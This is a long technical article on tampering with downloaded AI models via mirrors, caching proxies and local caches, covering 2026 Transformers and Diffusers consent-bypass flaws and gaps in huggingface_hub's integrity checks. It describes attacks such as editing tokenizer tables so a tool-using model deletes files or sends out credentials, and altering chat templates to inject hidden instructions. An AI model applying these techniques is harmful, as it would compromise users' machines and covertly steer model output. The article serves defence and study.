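# Tampering with AI models during download: interception, mirrors and poisoned caches

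## How a model reaches a user's machine and where it can be changed

Tampering with an AI model during download means changing one of its files somewhere between the publisher and the user, without changing the publisher's own copy. This is a particular concern for models because some include Python code that the loading software runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions. Anyone who can change that code before it reaches the user can therefore run their own program on the machine. An attacker who controls a point between the publisher and the user, and can change files that pass through it or are stored there, is called an attacker-in-the-middle.

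Publishers mostly share open models through hubs, which are sites that host models for download. The largest is Hugging Face, where Siddiq, Romel and colleagues counted about 2.1 million model repositories (*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, 2026). ModelScope and OpenCSG are smaller hubs.

### What the publisher uploads

A model on a hub lives in a repository, which is a folder of files plus their history. The publisher's own copy on the hub is called the upstream repository. Git, the version-control system programmers use for source code, tracks the history. Each time the publisher saves a set of changes, Git records a commit and identifies it with a hash, a string of letters and digits. A version of the repository is called a revision, and Hugging Face's *Sharing* guide lists three ways to request one: by branch, tag or commit hash. The publisher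 can move a branch or tag to a newer commit, but a commit hash always refers to the same commit. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, a user who names no revision gets whatever the "main" branch holds at the time.

Most of the download is weights, the numbers that training produced, which often run to many gigabytes. The download also includes the configuration, a short text file with facts such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. Both are data, so the user also needs code that builds the layers and does the computation in each one. Hugging Face's *Loading models* guide uses "architecture" for the skeleton that this code builds and "checkpoint" for a set of weights that fits it. When the architecture is familiar, such as BERT, the Transformers library already includes the code, and the user only has to download data.

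This arrangement fails when a model has a new architecture. Suppose researchers invent a new positional encoding, the part of a language model that represents the order of the words. Transformers has no code for it, and a configuration file can only set options that existing code supports. So, as Siddiq and colleagues explain, the researchers have to publish their Python code with the weights, or every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* guide shows a repository of this kind, with weights, a configuration and at least two Python files. An entry in the configuration, `auto_map`, links the library's general loading functions to the publisher's own classes. Transformers runs the Python files, known as custom code, only if the user turns on the trust setting, `trust_remote_code`.

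In discussions that Siddiq and colleagues collected, some developers asked maintainers to move model-specific code into the official libraries, which would remove the Python from the download.

### From the hub to the disk

When the user types the one line that loads the model, the client, a Python library called `huggingface_hub`, first sends a request to huggingface.co for information about each file. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* reference says this includes the commit, the size, the address to fetch the file from, and an ETag, a label for that version of the file. Small files then come from huggingface.co itself. For files larger than a few megabytes, the address can lead to a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers around the world that keep copies close to users.

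The split exists because Git handles huge files poorly. The repository holds a small pointer file in place of each large file, which is kept in remote storage. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer includes the large file's size and SHA-256 digest. A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's bytes, and it changes if the bytes change.

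Hugging Face (2024) described keeping uploads in Amazon's S3 storage and delivering downloads through Amazon's CloudFront CDN. The company has since moved to a storage system called Xet, which splits files into chunks. Under Hugging Face's *Download Protocol*, a newer client gets a list of the file's chunks and short-lived addresses for them from a storage service, then downloads the chunks and joins them on the user's machine. Older clients cannot join chunks, so a server called the Git LFS Bridge reassembles the file and sends it whole, as Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) describes. Even a simple download can therefore involve several servers with different names. A forum thread from July 2026, *Download via Xet*, quotes the official list of nine hostnames that a company firewall has to allow.

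Custom code mostly stays off the large-file route, because a modelling file is usually only kilobytes of text and, by the size rule, should come straight from huggingface.co. Someone who controlled only the large-file storage could therefore change the weights but normally not the Python files. (Weights can also be dangerous if they are in pickle, an older Python format that can run code when a program opens it, but that is a separate problem.) A mirror or proxy can handle every file in the repository, so it doesn't keep the code separate from the weights in this way.

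The `HF_ENDPOINT` setting makes a client send its requests to an address other than huggingface.co, and Hugging Face's *Environment variables* page suggests it for organizations with a private hub. The new address may belong to a mirror, which offers copies of another hub's repositories, or to a caching proxy, which fetches files for its users and keeps copies for later requests. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* page describes a caching proxy that gives a company's staff access to a cached version of the hub. Pulp's *hf cli integration* guide describes a server that lets users keep loading cached models while the hub is down. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports monitoring more than 705,000 models for malicious code on a mirrored copy of Hugging Face inside the infrastructure of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Models can also arrive through peer-to-peer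 systems such as Dragonfly, described in CNCF's *The problem* (2026), in which machines in a cluster pass pieces of a model to one another.

After downloading the files, the client saves them in a local folder called the hub cache so that it doesn't have to download them again for the next load. Transformers imports custom code from a second folder, the module cache. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables* page, the client waits ten seconds by default for the hub to return a file's latest metadata, then falls back on the copy already in the hub cache.

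Besides digests, TLS and signatures can protect a model along this route. TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, encrypts a connection and authenticates the server's name. It protects bytes in transit but doesn't ensure that the server had the right file. A signature is a value, computed with a private key, that lets others check who vouched for a digest. Unlike TLS, it can stay with a file through any number of servers.

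| Point | Who controls it | What it takes to change a file there |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream repository | The publisher, on the hub's servers | The publisher's login or access token, or control of the hub itself |
| Large-file storage and CDN | The hub and its cloud suppliers | Access to the storage or the delivery servers; this reaches weights, seldom custom code |
| Network path | Internet providers, employers, whoever runs the local network | A connection without TLS, or a certificate that the client wrongly accepts |
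| Mirror or caching proxy | The organization or person who runs it | Administrator access or a flaw in the server; TLS to that server does not help |
| Hub cache and module cache | The user, and anyone else who can write to the folders | Permission to write there; no position on the network at all |

### Three ways for harmful code to arrive

Siddiq and colleagues describe three threat scenarios. In a *malicious fork*, an attacker copies a good model, adds harmful code and uploads it to their own repository as an improved or compatible version. With a *compromised trusted account*, the attacker takes over a maintainer's account and uploads the harmful version to the genuine repository, where the existing badges and download count make it look trustworthy. An *attacker-in-the-middle* changes the custom code during transfer, or in a mirror, registry, proxy or cache, without altering the hub's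 copy.

Suppose a lab publishes a model called Heron with a file named `modeling_heron.py`, and an engineer at a bank wants to use it. If the attacker has made a fork, the harmful file is on the hub under the wrong owner's name, which the engineer might notice. If the attacker has stolen the lab's account, the name is right, but the history includes a commit that nobody at the lab made. Everyone who loads the newest version gets the harmful file, so many people could report it.

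Suppose the attacker has instead broken into the bank's caching proxy and edited the copy of `modeling_heron.py` there. Only people at the bank receive the harmful version. On the hub, the name is right, the history has no extra commit and the file is the one the lab wrote, so the hub's malware scanners correctly find nothing.

This also gets around Hugging Face's standard advice, which is to switch on the trust setting only for repositories that users trust and whose code they have read. The engineer can read every line of `modeling_heron.py` on the hub's web page and correctly conclude that it is harmless, but the bank's machine runs a different file.

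The attacker-in-the-middle doesn't quite fit the threat model of Siddiq and colleagues. They assume that every attacker has an account on the platform, and they name two kinds, a malicious developer and a compromised maintainer. Someone who breaks into a proxy is neither, and needs no account. Siddiq and colleagues also mention Hugging Face's cache directories as an example of what hosting platforms store, although the hub cache is on the user's machine. The earlier threat model of Zhao and colleagues doesn't include interception. Their attackers upload malicious files, use leaked access tokens or register the abandoned names of once-respected models. Both groups focused mainly on what attackers put on a hub, and their measurements reflect that.

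### How many models bring code

Siddiq and colleagues measured how many models come with custom code. They started from the list of fifteen popular hubs in *Models Are Codes* and kept those that were publicly accessible, had a practical way to list every repository, offered models that load through standard functions, and supported custom code. The five that qualified were Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope, OpenMMLab (a collection of mostly computer-vision models) and PyTorch Hub (which belongs to the PyTorch machine-learning library).

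For each repository they collected the tags and the list of files. They counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code`, a file named `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`, or a Python file whose name began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`. The count included 1.74% of repositories on Hugging Face (36,697 of 2,107,935), 3.20% on OpenCSG (6,165 of 192,556) and 4.65% on ModelScope (3,193 of 68,736). It also included all 16 repositories on OpenMMLab and all 26 on PyTorch Hub.

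The figure for OpenMMLab is 100% because that platform has its own loading library, so the researchers included everything on it without applying the rule. OpenCSG's total includes copies from elsewhere. The platform added a mirroring feature in 2024 and, according to the study, thousands of outside repositories then arrived in bulk. The file-name rule can both overcount and undercount. It includes any repository with an `__init__.py` file, which Hugging Face notes can be empty, and it misses repositories with unusual file names and no tag. The researchers also analyzed which functions call which others, and found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files in the collected repositories might run during loading. That analysis can miss code that Python assembles only while running, so they treat their estimate of exposure as a lower bound.

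Although 1.74% is a small share, the five hubs together have about 46,000 repositories with custom code. The percentages count repositories, not downloads, so DeepSeek-R1, a very widely used model that Siddiq and colleagues give as an example of custom code, counts the same as an abandoned test upload. New repositories with custom code on Hugging Face rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. The researchers attribute that peak to the release of the Llama 4 and Qwen-3 models in the same month, which is plausible, but the only evidence they give is that the dates match.

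These figures measure exposure, or roughly how many models give users a reason to switch on the trust setting, which could let a changed Python file run. They don't measure interception, because the researchers took their files from the hubs. In an attacker-in-the-middle case the hub's copy is clean, so even a perfect scan of all 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories would have missed every instance. The researchers also caution that private company registries may look different from the public hubs, and many caching proxies sit on company networks.

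## How a changed file comes to run

### One load, step by step

Suppose the engineer at the bank loads Heron with Transformers. The library first fetches the configuration, `config.json`, and works out which commit it came from. In Hugging Face's source code from mid-2026, it then looks for an `auto_map` entry that names a custom class and for a built-in class for this type of model. Heron has a new architecture, so the library finds the entry but no built-in class.

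The library then checks the trust setting. The load continues if the engineer has turned it on and stops with an error if they have turned it off. If they haven't set it, the library prints a question with the repository's name and a link to its web page, and the engineer has 15 seconds to agree.

Only then does the library fetch `modeling_heron.py`. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes this order (consent first, download second) as normal for the classes that load configurations, models, tokenizers and image processors. In one exception, CVE-2026-80047, an optional Python file reached the disk before the user had answered, though it didn't run without consent. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.)

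The library copies the file into the module cache, along with any other repository files it depends on, and imports the copy. Importing a Python file runs it from top to bottom, so a harmful line outside any function takes effect before the weights load. The code runs with the engineer's permissions, which at the bank probably cover their files, saved credentials and network access.

Just before the import, the library computes a SHA-256 digest of the Python files. Hugging Face's code compares this digest only with one it stored earlier in the same running program, to decide whether it needs to run the file again. It has no digest from the publisher to compare with, so this comparison doesn't detect tampering. If an attacker has changed the file, the library treats its digest as new and runs the file.

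Some models have both a built-in class and custom code. With the trust setting off or unset, Transformers uses the built-in class without prompting the user. With it on, Transformers uses the repository's class instead, unless the user has registered their own. Some people turn the setting on in every script to avoid errors. An attacker-in-the-middle who can edit the configuration and supply a Python file could add custom code to a model whose publisher never wrote any, so these users' exposure extends beyond the 1.74% of Hugging Face repositories with custom code.

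### What the user agrees to

The user approves a repository by name before the code arrives. The library then runs the code without comparing it with anything the user has read, so nothing in the approval step authenticates it.

Even without an attacker, the publisher can change the code after it has been reviewed. Hugging Face recommends loading a fixed revision for this reason. A trust setting saved in a script also doesn't expire, so a setting saved after a review in March still applies to whatever the script downloads in November.

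The same gap affects the careful engineer at the bank, who read the clean file on the hub and then received a changed one from the caching proxy. Waiting for the library's prompt before turning on the trust setting wouldn't have helped, because the link in the prompt always leads to hf.co. Hugging Face wrote that address into the library instead of taking it from the setting that sends downloads elsewhere, so an engineer who followed the link would inspect the clean copy again. The library also logs a warning to check the files for malicious additions when it downloads new code and the user hasn't named a revision, but the warning gives huggingface.co as the source, which would be wrong at the bank.

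Hugging Face designed the trust setting to control whether downloaded code may run, so nobody should expect it to authenticate that code. The control is useful. If the engineer were loading an ordinary BERT model with the setting off, Transformers would normally ignore any Python an attacker added to the download. But the advice to turn the setting on after reading the code is weak, because it works only if the downloaded code is the same code the user read.

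### Flaws that bypassed consent in 2026

Several flaws disclosed in 2026 let code run when the user had given no valid consent.

The simplest flaw to trigger was CVE-2026-4372 in Transformers. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces it to how the library read `config.json`. Transformers copied nearly every field from that file into its internal settings, including a private setting that determined which software computed attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another. If that setting's value looked like the name of a hub repository, the library downloaded a Python package from there and imported it, regardless of the trust setting. The user saw no warning, and the model loaded normally.

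According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines with the optional `kernels` package installed, and version 5.3.0 fixed it in March 2026. MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. The narrower range is probably right, since Pluto Security identified the change that introduced the vulnerable path, but upgrading to 5.3.0 fixes the flaw in either case.

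Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions while the flaw was open. In the same period, `kernels` had only about 1.7 million downloads. Pluto Security argues that the `kernels` requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because the package is common on GPU servers with valuable credentials. The requirement surely both reduced the risk and concentrated it. Many users were also slow to upgrade. The CVE record appeared 81 days after the fix, and vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs nearly three months after the fix.

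The fix blocks two private fields and requires the trust setting for attention packages from outside an official Hugging Face collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of blocked fields protects only against dangers someone has already thought of.

A related flaw, CVE-2026-5241, affected Transformers 5.2.0's support for LightGlue, an image-matching model. According to *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, data in the model's configuration overrode the user's trust setting. According to GitLab, the model's code ran even for users who had explicitly refused it.

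#### FaceHugger: checking one thing and running another

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes a group of flaws in it with a common cause. Diffusers checked the trust setting while downloading a model. Later it reread the configuration from disk, chose again which Python file to import, and imported that file without checking the trust setting again. Custom code would therefore bypass the setting if the first stage missed it and the later stage found it.

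In CVE-2026-44827, the two stages used different rules for recognizing custom code, so a file with a particular name passed the check and then ran. CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026). In one, the user took a model from one repository and its pipeline (the code that runs the model's parts in order) from another, and Diffusers looked for custom code only in the first. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder, which skipped the download stage and its check.

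CVE-2026-45804 was a race condition in Diffusers, which requested the configuration, checked it, and then requested the rest of the repository separately. If the user hadn't specified a fixed commit, each request fetched the newest version. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could pass the check with a clean configuration and then have Diffusers use a different one.

Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds in local testing, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) gives about 0.5. The attack also needed a first or forced download, because Diffusers skipped the second request if all the expected files were already in the hub cache. Hitting one chosen victim would be very difficult, but an attacker willing to hit anyone could keep switching a popular repository back and forth. If 10,000 first downloads a day were spread evenly, one would start about every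 nine seconds, and a 0.3-second gap would catch one for roughly every 29 switches. Anyone whose two requests both reached the changed version would get the usual error about custom code, so other users would notice something odd. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) recorded no evidence of real exploitation as of 27 November.

Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all these flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads the Python module.

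Zaban and Shani also found a similar weakness in Transformers. The library records the commit when it fetches the configuration, but some loading routes don't pass that commit on when they fetch the Python file. If the publisher's repository changes between the two fetches, the user gets code newer than their configuration. Transformers prints a warning and runs it. The attack works only if the user has already turned on the trust setting, so it isn't a bypass in the same sense. The attacker swaps the code after the user has agreed to run it. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, but Zaban and Shani don't name a version that fixes it.

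#### Which flaws would help an interceptor

The published demonstrations and attack descriptions all involve a malicious repository. None shows interception, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each flaw works.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Could an attacker-in-the-middle use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with `kernels` | 5.3.0 | Yes, by changing one field in the configuration |
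| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers 5.2.0 (LightGlue) | A later release | Probably, since the override came from configuration data |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | Yes, if they could add a file to the download |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | Yes, and a mirror's operator would have no race to win |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | Sometimes, depending on how the user loads the model |
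| Commit not passed on | Transformers, some loading routes | No fixed version given | It would add little |

CVE-2026-4372 would have suited an interceptor best, because it needed only one changed line in a small text file and worked on users who had never turned on the trust setting. The race would also be much easier to win from a mirror than from a repository, because the mirror answers both requests and whoever controls it could return a different version each time, whatever the timing. The Transformers weakness helps a dishonest publisher or someone with a stolen account, but it adds little for an interceptor, who can just change the Python file if the victim has turned on the trust setting.

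### Files that do harm without custom code

An attacker can also leave the Python files alone.

**Pickle weights.** Pickle files can run code because they store instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and one of those instructions can start a program. PyTorch's `weights_only` mode restricts loading to numerical arrays and simple values. This helps a great deal, but the mode has failed to block malicious code, and programs have failed to use it. Pluto Security compares CVE-2026-4372 with CVE-2025-32434, in which a crafted file ran code despite the restricted mode. Corgea's *HuggingFace Transformers allows for arbitrary code execution in the `Trainer` class* describes how Transformers' training code opened a checkpoint file without the restriction. That flaw affected users of PyTorch versions below 2.6 and was fixed in Transformers 5.0.0rc3.

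**Tokenizers.** A language model works with numbered tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokenizer converts the user's text into token numbers and the model's output back into text, using a table usually stored in a file called `tokenizer.json`. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a report from the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed single entries in this table for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The weights stayed the same and the model chose the same token numbers as before, but the changed entries now matched those numbers to different text.

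Divyanshu demonstrated three edits, all on a model that could use tools. One sent web addresses in the model's output through another server. Another replaced a harmless command for listing files with one that deleted a file. The third added an extra tool call to each genuine one, and Divyanshu used these extra calls to send credentials out of the test machine. The technique works with weights in three common formats, safetensors, ONNX and GGUF, and fine-tuning the model doesn't remove the edit.

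These demonstrations depend on software that acts on the model's output without human approval. In a plain chat window, the deleting command would only appear as strange text. The edits also affect ordinary answers, because a changed token produces the changed text wherever the model uses it. In the file-deletion case, the model's reply named the wrong command, but an automated coding assistant could do serious damage before anyone read the reply. NVIDIA points out that an attacker with write access to the local cache can control the table without access to the publisher's account.

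**Chat templates.** A chat template is a short piece of text with simple code that turns a conversation into the single string the model reads. It marks where each speaker begins and can add standing instructions. Someone who changes the template can add a hidden instruction to every conversation, such as to recommend a certain website, and neither the user nor the application's developer would see it in the messages they wrote. The Transformers library runs templates in a restricted environment, so a changed template there mainly endangers what the model reads and writes, and much less the machine itself.

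Since the trust setting controls only whether repository code runs, turning it off does nothing about a changed tokenizer or template.

### What the defences leave open

The safetensors format holds arrays of numbers and their descriptions, with no instructions to run, so it removes the pickle problem for weights. By default, though, Hugging Face loads safetensors files only "if they're available". A mirror could hide the safetensors file and offer one in the older pickle format, leaving PyTorch's restricted mode as the remaining protection. If the user sets the `use_safetensors` option, loading fails when the safetensors file is missing.

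A safe format also doesn't guarantee that the weights are the publisher's or that the Python code is safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that weights-only formats move the trust problem to the code that builds the model, which the user still has to get from somewhere.

They also tested two loaders advertised as safe ways to restore a whole model: the safe mode of Keras, a deep-learning library, and Skops, a tool for sharing models made with the scikit-learn library. Both rely on JSON, a plain text format for data, yet the researchers found six new flaws across them that let a file run code. In one, a Keras configuration could name an ordinary Python function in place of a model layer, and the loader would call it. As in CVE-2026-4372, the code was run by the program reading the JSON, since JSON can't run anything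 itself. After the second Keras flaw, Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary, although the Keras developers later fixed the third.

**Built-in model classes.** The best protection against changed Python files is to leave the trust setting off and use only architectures that Transformers already includes, because the library then doesn't need to run those files. Most models on Hugging Face can be loaded this way, but a new architecture like Heron's can't. The protection also fails if the library has a flaw like CVE-2026-4372, so users need to keep the library up to date. An attacker can still change the weights, tokenizer and template.

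**Reviewed local copies.** The engineer could download Heron's files to a folder on the bank's disk, read the Python code there, and load the model from that folder. The code that runs is then the code they reviewed, provided nobody else can write to the folder.

Even when a model is loaded from a local folder, its configuration can name a class in a different repository, and Hugging Face's code will then fetch the Python file from there. Offline mode, which Hugging Face recommends for machines that run already downloaded models, prevents this. Libraries have also had too few checks on local folders. Two of the Diffusers variants worked only because loading from a folder skipped the check. In Transformers, a local folder's custom text-generation code ran without the trust setting until a change in June 2026, *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*.

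Someone then has to read the code, because scanning software is a poor substitute. Siddiq and colleagues ran four malware and model scanners on their collection, including ClamAV and PickleScan, and found nothing in the code that could run during loading. That is weak evidence of safety, because these tools mostly examine weight files. Bandit, a general checker for Python, raised alerts in 7.70% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its alerts there were about `assert`, a common and usually harmless statement.

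**Sandboxing.** All these measures try to keep harmful code from running, while a sandbox limits what the code can reach if it runs anyway. Pluto Security recommends loading models in isolated containers with no credentials from the host machine, no outbound network access and as little file access as possible. The security executive Jeremy Powell likewise recommends controlling outgoing traffic, dividing networks and handling credentials carefully (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*).

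Loading a model doesn't require network access, so a company can download and load it in separate jobs and give only the download job network access and passwords. Malicious code that runs during loading would have no passwords to steal and no way to send data out. This defence depends less than the others here on guessing where the next flaw will be.

The sandbox doesn't protect the data that has to pass in and out of it, so changed code can still read every prompt that users send to the model and alter every answer. If the bank connects Heron to a tool that runs commands elsewhere on its network, a command from an edited tokenizer will leave the sandbox as ordinary output.

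## What the download client checks by default

The Hugging Face client checks that a file arrived whole, but not that it is the file the publisher uploaded. This is easy to miss because the client handles values that look like digests at nearly every step.

### One file, from request to cache

Suppose the engineer at the bank loads Heron for the first time and the client needs `modeling_heron.py`. The client first sends a HEAD request, which asks the server for the headers of a reply without the file itself. It reads the commit hash, ETag, size and download address from those headers, plus some extra details if the file is in Xet storage.

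The client requires the server's response to include a commit hash and an ETag. If the commit hash is missing, the client shows an error saying that the file may not be on huggingface.co and that the user should check their firewall, proxy and certificates. This check detects a misconfigured network that returns an unrelated web page, but not a malicious mirror, because any server can send a commit hash in a header.

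Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* explains that the ETag is the Git SHA-1 hash for a file stored in Git and the SHA-256 digest for a large file. The ETag from the real hub therefore depends on the file's bytes, and the client could recompute it after the download, but it uses the ETag only to name the file.

A file's ETag determines where it goes in the hub cache. Hugging Face describes three folders for each repository. The `blobs` folder holds the files themselves, named by ETag. The `snapshots` folder has a subfolder for each commit, with links that give the files their ordinary names. The `refs` folder records which commit each branch or tag last pointed to. If `blobs` already has a file named with the right ETag, the client links to it and downloads nothing. It doesn't hash the stored file to check that the contents still match the ETag.

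If the file isn't there, the client downloads it to a temporary file from whatever address was in the headers, without checking the host against an approved list. When the address is on a different host from the hub, the client leaves out the user's access token, which protects the token but not the file. If the connection drops, the client tries to resume and gives up after five attempts without new data. It then compares the number of bytes it wrote with the expected size and stops with an error if they differ. Otherwise, it moves the file into `blobs` under the ETag and adds the link.

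On this ordinary HTTP route, neither the client's code from July 2026 nor the older release that Hugging Face documents computes a digest of the downloaded file. The library has since moved to version 2, and Rancher's *huggingface-hub python library* lists releases up to 2.4.0, so a team that relies on this detail should read the download function in its installed version.

The size check became slightly looser in September 2026. Before then, a download failed if the reply to the HEAD request gave no size. According to the release notes *pypi huggingface-hub 1.31.0*, the client now continues and checks the file against the size given in the reply that delivers it, "when available". This makes downloads more reliable, but the file and the size it is checked against then come from the same reply. If that reply gives no size either, the client can't check the size.

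The client makes one check aimed at a hostile server. Its main download functions reject any file name that leads out of the download folder, which a server could otherwise use to write to another part of the disk. According to the same release notes, a function for copying whole folders lacked this protection on Windows until version 1.31.0.

The client does compute a SHA-256 digest in one case, when a user downloads to a folder of their choice instead of the hub cache. To save bandwidth, it hashes a file already in that folder and skips the download if the digest matches the hub's ETag. It does this only if it has no record of where the file came from and the ETag looks like a SHA-256 digest. If the digests differ, the client downloads the file again and checks only the length of the new copy.

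### What the length check catches

The length check was built to catch incomplete downloads, and it does this well. In the forum thread *Solving Interrupted Downloads of Large Models on Hugging Face*, a user's download of DeepSeek-V3 stopped with the error "Consistency check failed" because the file had the wrong size. Without the check, the client would have saved an incomplete file as if it were whole.

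Mercurial, a version-control system similar to Git, also checks the length of downloads, but for a different reason. Its large-file client already compared each download with a hash, but a mismatch didn't show whether the server had crashed partway through or had sent the wrong file. Mercurial's *lfs* change log calls the first "merely annoying" and the second "very scary". The developers added the length check to tell them apart, because if the file is too short, the server probably crashed. The hash would have caught either failure anyway, whereas the Hugging Face client's ordinary route relies on the length check alone.

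A corrupted file can pass the client's default checks. The release notes *pypi huggingface-hub 1.18.0* describe a bug on certain shared file systems, where file locks appeared to work but didn't. Several downloads of the same file could then write to one temporary file and "silently corrupt" the cache. The fix gives every download its own temporary file. The corruption was accidental, but a digest comparison at the end of each download should have detected it and raised an error.

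Tampering is harder to catch than accidental damage, because the attacker can choose what the client compares the file with. Suppose the genuine `modeling_heron.py` is 20,000 bytes long and has the ETag A. The table shows four downloads of this file by a client that checks only the length. The last two columns show what would happen if the client also compared the file with the ETag, or with a digest that the engineer had obtained from the lab by a separate route.

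| Download | Size and ETag in the headers | Bytes received | Length check | Comparison with the ETag | Comparison with the lab's digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | 20,000; A | 20,000 | Passes | Would pass | Would pass |
| Connection breaks and retries fail | 20,000; A | 12,000 | Fails | Would fail | Would fail |
| Dishonest mirror describes its own changed file | 20,600; B | 20,600 | Passes | Would pass | Would fail |
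| Attacker edits a stored file but can't change the headers | 20,000; A | 20,000 | Passes | Would fail | Would fail |

The dishonest mirror passes the client's checks because it sends both the file and the values that describe it. It can add 600 bytes of code, report the new size of 20,600 bytes and send a matching ETag. Even a client that hashed every file and compared the result with the ETag would accept the altered file. TLS doesn't help either, because it only confirms that the engineer reached the mirror they asked for.

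The attacker in the last row can edit a stored file but not its headers, so they have to keep the file's length the same. This is fairly easy in a text file, where comments and blank lines can go almost anywhere. Comparing the file with its ETag would stop this attacker.

Heron's weights are an example of where that comparison would be most useful. As with other large files, huggingface.co sends the headers, including the SHA-256 digest, while a different server may send the bytes. Someone who had broken into only the second server couldn't change the digest. On the ordinary route, the client has both the digest and the file but doesn't compare them. The comparison would be fairly quick, since hashing a 100-gigabyte model at a gigabyte a second takes less than two minutes. Hugging Face offers it as a separate command, `hf cache verify`, which *github huggingface/huggingface_hub v1.1.0* introduced.

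If an attacker did get the length wrong, the user might not suspect tampering, because the client reports the failure as a network problem and suggests downloading the file again. Retrying is almost always the right response, since broken connections are much more common than attacks. But a bank that repeatedly sees this error for a small Python file, on a connection that otherwise works, should check its proxy before trying again.

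The ordinary download route in Hugging Face's code doesn't perform the "Automatic SHA256 verification for each file chunk" that OmniGenBench's *Model & Dataset Downloading* guide lists among the advantages of using `huggingface_hub` version 0.20.0 or later. Anyone who relied on the guide might reasonably skip their own digest check, thinking the client had already made one.

### Xet downloads

The client can also transfer large files with a package called `hf_xet`. Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* announced that version 1.0 of the client, released in October 2025, fully adopted the package. Xet storage identifies each chunk of a file by a hash of its content, so two versions of a model can share identical chunks.

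In the July 2026 code, the client reads a Xet file hash, which is separate from the ETag, from the headers of the hub's reply. For a pinned commit, it can instead get the hash from a saved list of the repository's files, which also came from the hub. `hf_xet` sends the hash to the storage service to get the list of chunks, then downloads only those that aren't already on the machine.

The client requests a file by its hash, which identifies the content the storage service should send. To detect that the service sent something else, the client would have to recompute the hash from the bytes it received and compare the two. Hugging Face's description of the download steps, in the client's code, doesn't include that comparison, and the Python client doesn't make it. On this route, the Python client doesn't compare the length itself either, but passes the expected size to `hf_xet` and moves the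 finished file into the cache. Any protection against changed chunks therefore has to come from inside `hf_xet`, and a defender shouldn't assume it exists just because a description of the storage system mentions hashes.

If `hf_xet` does check every chunk and the finished file, an attacker who controlled only the chunk storage would fail, because the expected hash comes from huggingface.co. A dishonest mirror that supplied the headers would still succeed. It could give the Xet hash of its own file or leave out the Xet details. If it left them out, the client would have no way to know that the original was in Xet storage, and would use the ordinary route, with its length check. The client also uses the ordinary route when `hf_xet` isn't installed, and the warning it prints is about speed.

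Custom code such as `modeling_heron.py` wouldn't normally be in Xet storage, so even perfect verification there would protect the weights but not the Python file.

### When the metadata request fails

The client can often load a model when it can't reach the hub. If the HEAD request fails, it looks in the hub cache. For a branch such as "main", it reads the last known commit from `refs` and looks for the file under that commit in `snapshots`. For a full commit hash, it looks directly in `snapshots`. If the file is there, the client uses it. If it isn't, the client may try the hub again with a longer timeout of 60 seconds, and it stops with an error if it still can't get the file.

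Using the cache when the hub is down is useful, for example to a bank that doesn't want its overnight jobs to fail. But the client in the July 2026 code also uses the cache after a wide range of other problems, including timeouts, failed connections, most error replies from the hub, and replies without a commit hash or an ETag. It stops instead if the hub replies that the requested file or revision doesn't exist, if the connection to a network proxy fails, or if the user has demanded a fresh download.

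An attacker who can only block traffic can use the fallback to keep old code on the machine, but not to add new code. Suppose the lab discovers a security flaw in `modeling_heron.py` and publishes a corrected file on Monday. If an attacker blocks the bank's HEAD requests, the bank keeps using last week's file, and every load appears to work. The fallback step itself logs no warning when the file comes from the hub cache. If the user has downloaded to their own folder, the client logs that it couldn't reach the hub and is using the existing file.

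The client also falls back to its cache when a repository is missing. If Hugging Face removes a repository because its code is malicious, a machine that already has the files can keep loading them. Taking a model down protects new users, but organizations that already downloaded it have to find and delete their own copies.

When the client's HTTP library rejects a server's certificate, it reports a failed connection, and the July 2026 code handles failed connections as an outage. So if TLS stopped an interception attempt during the HEAD request, and the file was already in the cache, the engineer would probably see a normal load and no sign of the attempt. Companies that want a warning need to get it from their network logs.

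### Clients that compare a digest

PyTorch Hub's function for downloading weights, `load_state_dict_from_url`, can check a file's hash, but the setting for this, `check_hash`, is off by default. When it is on, the file's name should include at least the first eight digits of the file's SHA-256 digest, as in `resnet50-0676ba61.pth`. The function hashes the download and stops with an error if the digits don't match.

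This check is better than an ETag comparison because the expected value is part of the file name in the web address, and that address is usually in code the user installed earlier. An attacker who controls only the server that delivers the weights can change the file but not the expected value in the user's code.

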